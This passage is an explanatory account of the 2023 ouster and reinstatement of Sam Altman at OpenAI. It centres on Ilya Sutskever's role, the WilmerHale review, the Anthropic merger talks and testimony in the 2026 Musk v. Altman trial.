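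The most dramatic explanation for the dismissal appeared on November 22, when press reports linked it to Q*, a secretive OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning. Q* could reportedly solve grade-school math problems, and people at the company had supposedly raised concerns about it with the board shortly before the removal. The idea that Sutskever in particular had seen something frightening appealed to people. Musk encouraged it, saying that if Sutskever "felt strongly enough to want to fire Sam", the world should know why.

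Little evidence supports the claim that Q* led the board to remove Altman. Toner has disputed that a technical advance frightened the directors, and the known parts of the memo don't mention one. The timing doesn't fit either, since Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Somebody may well have written to the board about Q*, but it would have been one more worry for directors who were already discussing dismissal.

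Nadella testified on May 11, 2026 that he had been "pretty surprised, to say the least" by Altman's removal, and that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. When he spoke with the directors, he could not get clear answers about their reasons. It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

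Nadella also said there may have been some "jealousies", which Windows Central overstated in its headline, *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of jealousy*. He was guessing at a motive because nobody had given him one, and Scott had already suggested Sutskever's rivalry with Pachocki in the email of November 19. His testimony is therefore weak evidence of why the board acted, though it is good evidence that the board failed to explain itself to the company's most important partner.

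### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned, he agreed to an inquiry into his conduct. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it. They interviewed several law firms and in December 2023 chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, Taylor announced in an OpenAI update (2023). Sutskever testified that the lawyers interviewed him. He said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been "too removed" to judge the integrity of the investigation.

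OpenAI announced the outcome of WilmerHale's investigation in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the law firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of worry that OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, that the company was moving too fast, that its finances were in trouble, or that it had misled investors, customers or partners. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Those challenges are much closer to the subject of Sutskever's memo than anything in the board's November 17 announcement.

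The firm criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Much of this followed from the secrecy that Sutskever had thought essential. If he was right that Altman would have made the discussions "disappear", a fairer process might have ended with Altman still in charge and Toner off the board. But the directors could have checked more of the memo with the witnesses it named before they acted, and prepared a fuller explanation for November 17.

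WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors could dismiss a chief executive with or without cause, so the second finding does not mean they were wrong to remove him. A board that has stopped trusting its chief executive may reasonably dismiss or keep him, and the finding is consistent with either choice. It suited the new board, which was about to endorse Altman's reinstatement and return him to his board seat.

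The firm also judged that the November 17 announcement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid. The published findings do not establish whether they were right about him.

OpenAI released only the committee's summary and kept the full report private, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The summary does not cover the startup fund, the DSB approvals or the alleged lies about Toner, so outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers concluded about them. It also does not explain why the board removed Brockman. Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down with "Sam and Greg", but the written findings mention only the breakdown with Altman.

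## Why Sutskever changed sides, and how he has explained it since

Sutskever misjudged how OpenAI's staff would react to Altman's removal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had expected them to cheer. Under oath, he said that he had not expected cheering, but that he also had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). When Eddy asked him why, he said, "That's what I thought." He had worked with many of them for years, but the plan's secrecy had probably kept him from asking what they thought.

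He was also slow to learn how badly things were going. According to Reuters, he said in court in 2026 that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and had not known at first that Microsoft was planning to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff. He probably heard about much of the trouble from colleagues and the other directors.

### The executives' warning

After the removal, the directors met OpenAI's executives. Sutskever recalled in the deposition that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

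Toner's position was defensible in principle, because the mission does not require OpenAI itself to build AGI, and a charity's directors may decide that its purpose is better served without the company it controls. But OpenAI's destruction would have served the mission only if what replaced it was safer. The staff would have kept working on AI, and if most of them had gone to Microsoft, they would have built much the same technology without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

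Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me." He could not remember how he had reacted in the meeting, so he may be overstating how firmly he held this position that weekend.

### The talks with Anthropic

By Sutskever's account, Toner told the other directors on a call that Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He then took part in a second call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and that the talks ended almost at once. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, pointed out that a deal could have put Dario Amodei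 in charge of OpenAI, where he had held a senior role until 2020.

Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger. Asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." His history with Amodei may explain more. Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, and Sutskever testified that Altman should have refused outright. The proposed merger would have given Amodei even more than he had asked for then.

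He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" of a merger, and Toner as the most supportive of all. Toner disputed this in a public reply to the deposition, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, in which she wrote, "This part is false." She said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic, and she disagreed with his recollection of the other directors. The same article says Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, though by his account she was the link between the two companies in either case.

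TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), an agency report from that week, gives a third version. Citing two people briefed on the matter, it said the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and that he had declined both. This contradicts any suggestion that Anthropic made the first move, but it is easier to reconcile with the excitement Sutskever remembered, since Amodei could have been interested on the call and declined after considering the obstacles.

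Eddy had asked Sutskever about Toner's connections before raising the merger. Toner had been associated with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. The questions served OpenAI, which was defending Altman and stood to gain if Toner looked partial to its rival Anthropic, but nothing in Sutskever's answers shows that Toner was acting for Anthropic.

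Whoever began the talks, they matter to Sutskever's reversal because they led him to believe, within two days of the vote, that his fellow directors were open to giving OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. By then or soon after, he also heard one of them say that OpenAI's destruction could be acceptable. He had voted to replace the chief executive but wanted the company to survive more or less as it was.

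### Murati, Shear and the employee letter

Murati, the interim chief executive, was meanwhile trying to bring Altman back. When he texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Ortutay and O'Brien. On Sunday, November 19, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Toner announced the appointment to staff on Slack.

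At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the directors' decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026) contrasts her remarks with Toner's testimony that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. Toner may be right about the first day or so, but by Sunday Murati had refused to put her name to the board's explanation and was working for Altman's return.

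On Monday morning Sutskever publicly changed sides. He said he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions", and *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he was also threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He was still one of the four directors, so the demand included his own resignation.

The threat came from the employee letter, which Sutskever had signed. Its signatories demanded that every current director resign and that Altman and Brockman return, and said they might otherwise follow the two men to a new Microsoft subsidiary. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Murati was the first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever and Murati, the two insiders who had given the directors their case against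 Altman, were now both calling for his return.

Sutskever's vote had been decisive on November 17, but he could not bring Altman back alone. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and he needed two of the other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, for a majority to reverse the decision. He still had public standing as the co-founder who had told Altman of the dismissal. When he disowned the result, the other directors lost the support of the only remaining board member who worked at OpenAI, and staff could see that even he thought the removal had gone wrong.

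The directors agreed to Altman's return on November 21, four days after they had dismissed him, and Sutskever voted for it. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo, who stayed on the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first return to the board.

Sutskever's reversal was only one of the pressures on the board. Mollman reported that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for the changes. Microsoft had no vote on the removal, but it had a good deal of influence over who would sit on the next board. Nadella testified in 2026 that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors who might join if Altman returned. Microsoft's group vetoed at least two of them, and one of the 14 later joined, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described these as suggestions,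 and ABC7 News reported that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

### Fear for the company

Sutskever has said he supported Altman's return because he wanted to save OpenAI. At the trial he called that support a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said.

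Reporters disagreed about what he meant. ABC7 News wrote that he had described "the situation" as a Hail Mary, and put the phrase next to his year of concerns about Altman's leadership, suggesting that he meant the removal. The *Observer*'s reading is more likely, because Ortutay and O'Brien also reported that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and the executives had used almost the same words to the directors in 2023. The known charges in the memo did not include a claim that Altman was about to destroy OpenAI.

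The explanation fits what he knew on November 20. Most of the staff were threatening to leave, Microsoft was ready to take them, and a proposed merger with Anthropic had failed. It also explains why he signed a letter whose threat, if carried out, would have produced the outcome he feared. He was betting that the other directors would give in.

The main weakness of the account is that Sutskever gave it late and had more to explain than anyone else. But his conduct at the time supports it. He opposed the merger, disagreed with Toner about the mission and gave up his board seat.

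### Pressure from colleagues

This fear is hard to separate from the pressure on Sutskever. The executives told him to his face that the company would not survive without Altman, and hundreds of people he had helped to recruit or lead were ready to resign. He had also broken with Brockman, who testified that the two had been "joined at the hip" until the removal. Any of this could have swayed someone who disliked conflict or wanted to keep his friends.

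But the threat to leave was also the reason to believe that OpenAI was in danger, so Sutskever's decision and its timing don't show whether he gave in to the threat or judged that the company could not survive it. If he hoped to repair his friendships with Altman and Brockman, he failed. A lawyer for OpenAI said in 2026 that he had been estranged from both ever since, despite attempts at reconciliation.

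### Money

Molo suggested a less flattering motive at the deposition, asking whether Sutskever had been worried about losing his OpenAI equity on the Saturday after the dismissal. "I was not concerned," Sutskever replied. His lawyer then stopped him from saying what he had thought the equity was worth.

Sutskever had to value his OpenAI stake in court, and put it at about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, Reuters reported. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) called him one of the company's largest individual shareholders. These sums are a poor guide to what he stood to lose in 2023. ABC7 News gives OpenAI's value as $20 billion in 2022 and $852 billion by the time of the trial, so most of the increase probably came after his reversal.

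His vote on November 17 put his shares at risk, but it is weak evidence that money did not drive him, because he had not expected a strong reaction from staff and may not have seen the risk. By Monday the danger was plain, and he would have had reason to want Altman back whether he was protecting his fortune or his life's work. There is no direct evidence that Sutskever acted for money, but no one can verify his denial.

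He also told Molo that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers, "because I don't know who else it would be", and that he had received no bills. He said he got no other financial benefit from the company and had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there. He had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year before.

Musk's lawyers asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to let them treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake, so that they could ask him leading questions. She refused, but gave both sides extra leeway because of his "unique position".

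Sutskever's financial interest affects some parts of his testimony more than others. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and send more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and a victory for Musk could have cost Sutskever a great deal. Sutskever's testimony that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit therefore served his own interest and deserves some caution. So does his account of the reversal, in which he appears as the company's rescuer. His testimony about Altman's dishonesty went against his interest as a shareholder, which makes it more credible. He also runs a competing AI company and could gain if people trusted Altman less, but that benefit is small and uncertain beside $7 billion in OpenAI shares.

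### Regret without retraction

In November 2023 Sutskever said he regretted taking part in the board's actions. He did not say that his complaints about Altman were wrong, and he has not said so under oath since.

Sutskever has since criticized the process. In his 2025 deposition he called it "rushed" and the board "inexperienced", and at the trial he said his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Some of this criticism applies to him too, since he had wanted the discussions kept from Altman, had not checked Murati's claims with the people involved, and had been on the board for at least six years.

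Sutskever's accusations against Altman have hardly changed. In 2025 he conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge but withdrew none of them, and in May 2026 he confirmed the main ones in front of the jury. He could not have denied writing the memo, which was already in evidence, but he could have said that he no longer believed it.

These positions are compatible, because a director can think that a chief executive deserves dismissal and also that dismissing him that week, in that way, would ruin the company. Sutskever also said at the deposition that he expected whoever ended up in charge of AGI to be, with very few exceptions, someone "very good with the way of power", and he compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get there. This view may explain how he came to accept the result,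 since a person who holds it could take Altman back without deciding that he was honest. But Sutskever did not name Altman, and he gave this as his view in 2025, so it is not evidence of what he thought in 2023.

### His departure and the verdict

When Altman returned, he wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that the two were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI, according to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*. Sutskever left in May 2024, almost exactly six months after the removal. Fortune (2024) reported that in June he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team shortly after he left. At the trial, Sutskever said that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term".

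He told Molo he left because he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". He did not mention the events of November. Those events probably made it harder for him to stay, since he had lost his board seat and fallen out with the two people who ran the company. In court he still spoke of OpenAI with attachment, saying, "I felt like I put my life into it."

The jury in Musk v. Altman decided nothing about the removal. On May 18, 2026, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors never reached the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so they made no finding on whether Altman had lied to his executives or board. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal,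 Fortune (2026) reported, but the judge suggested one would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.
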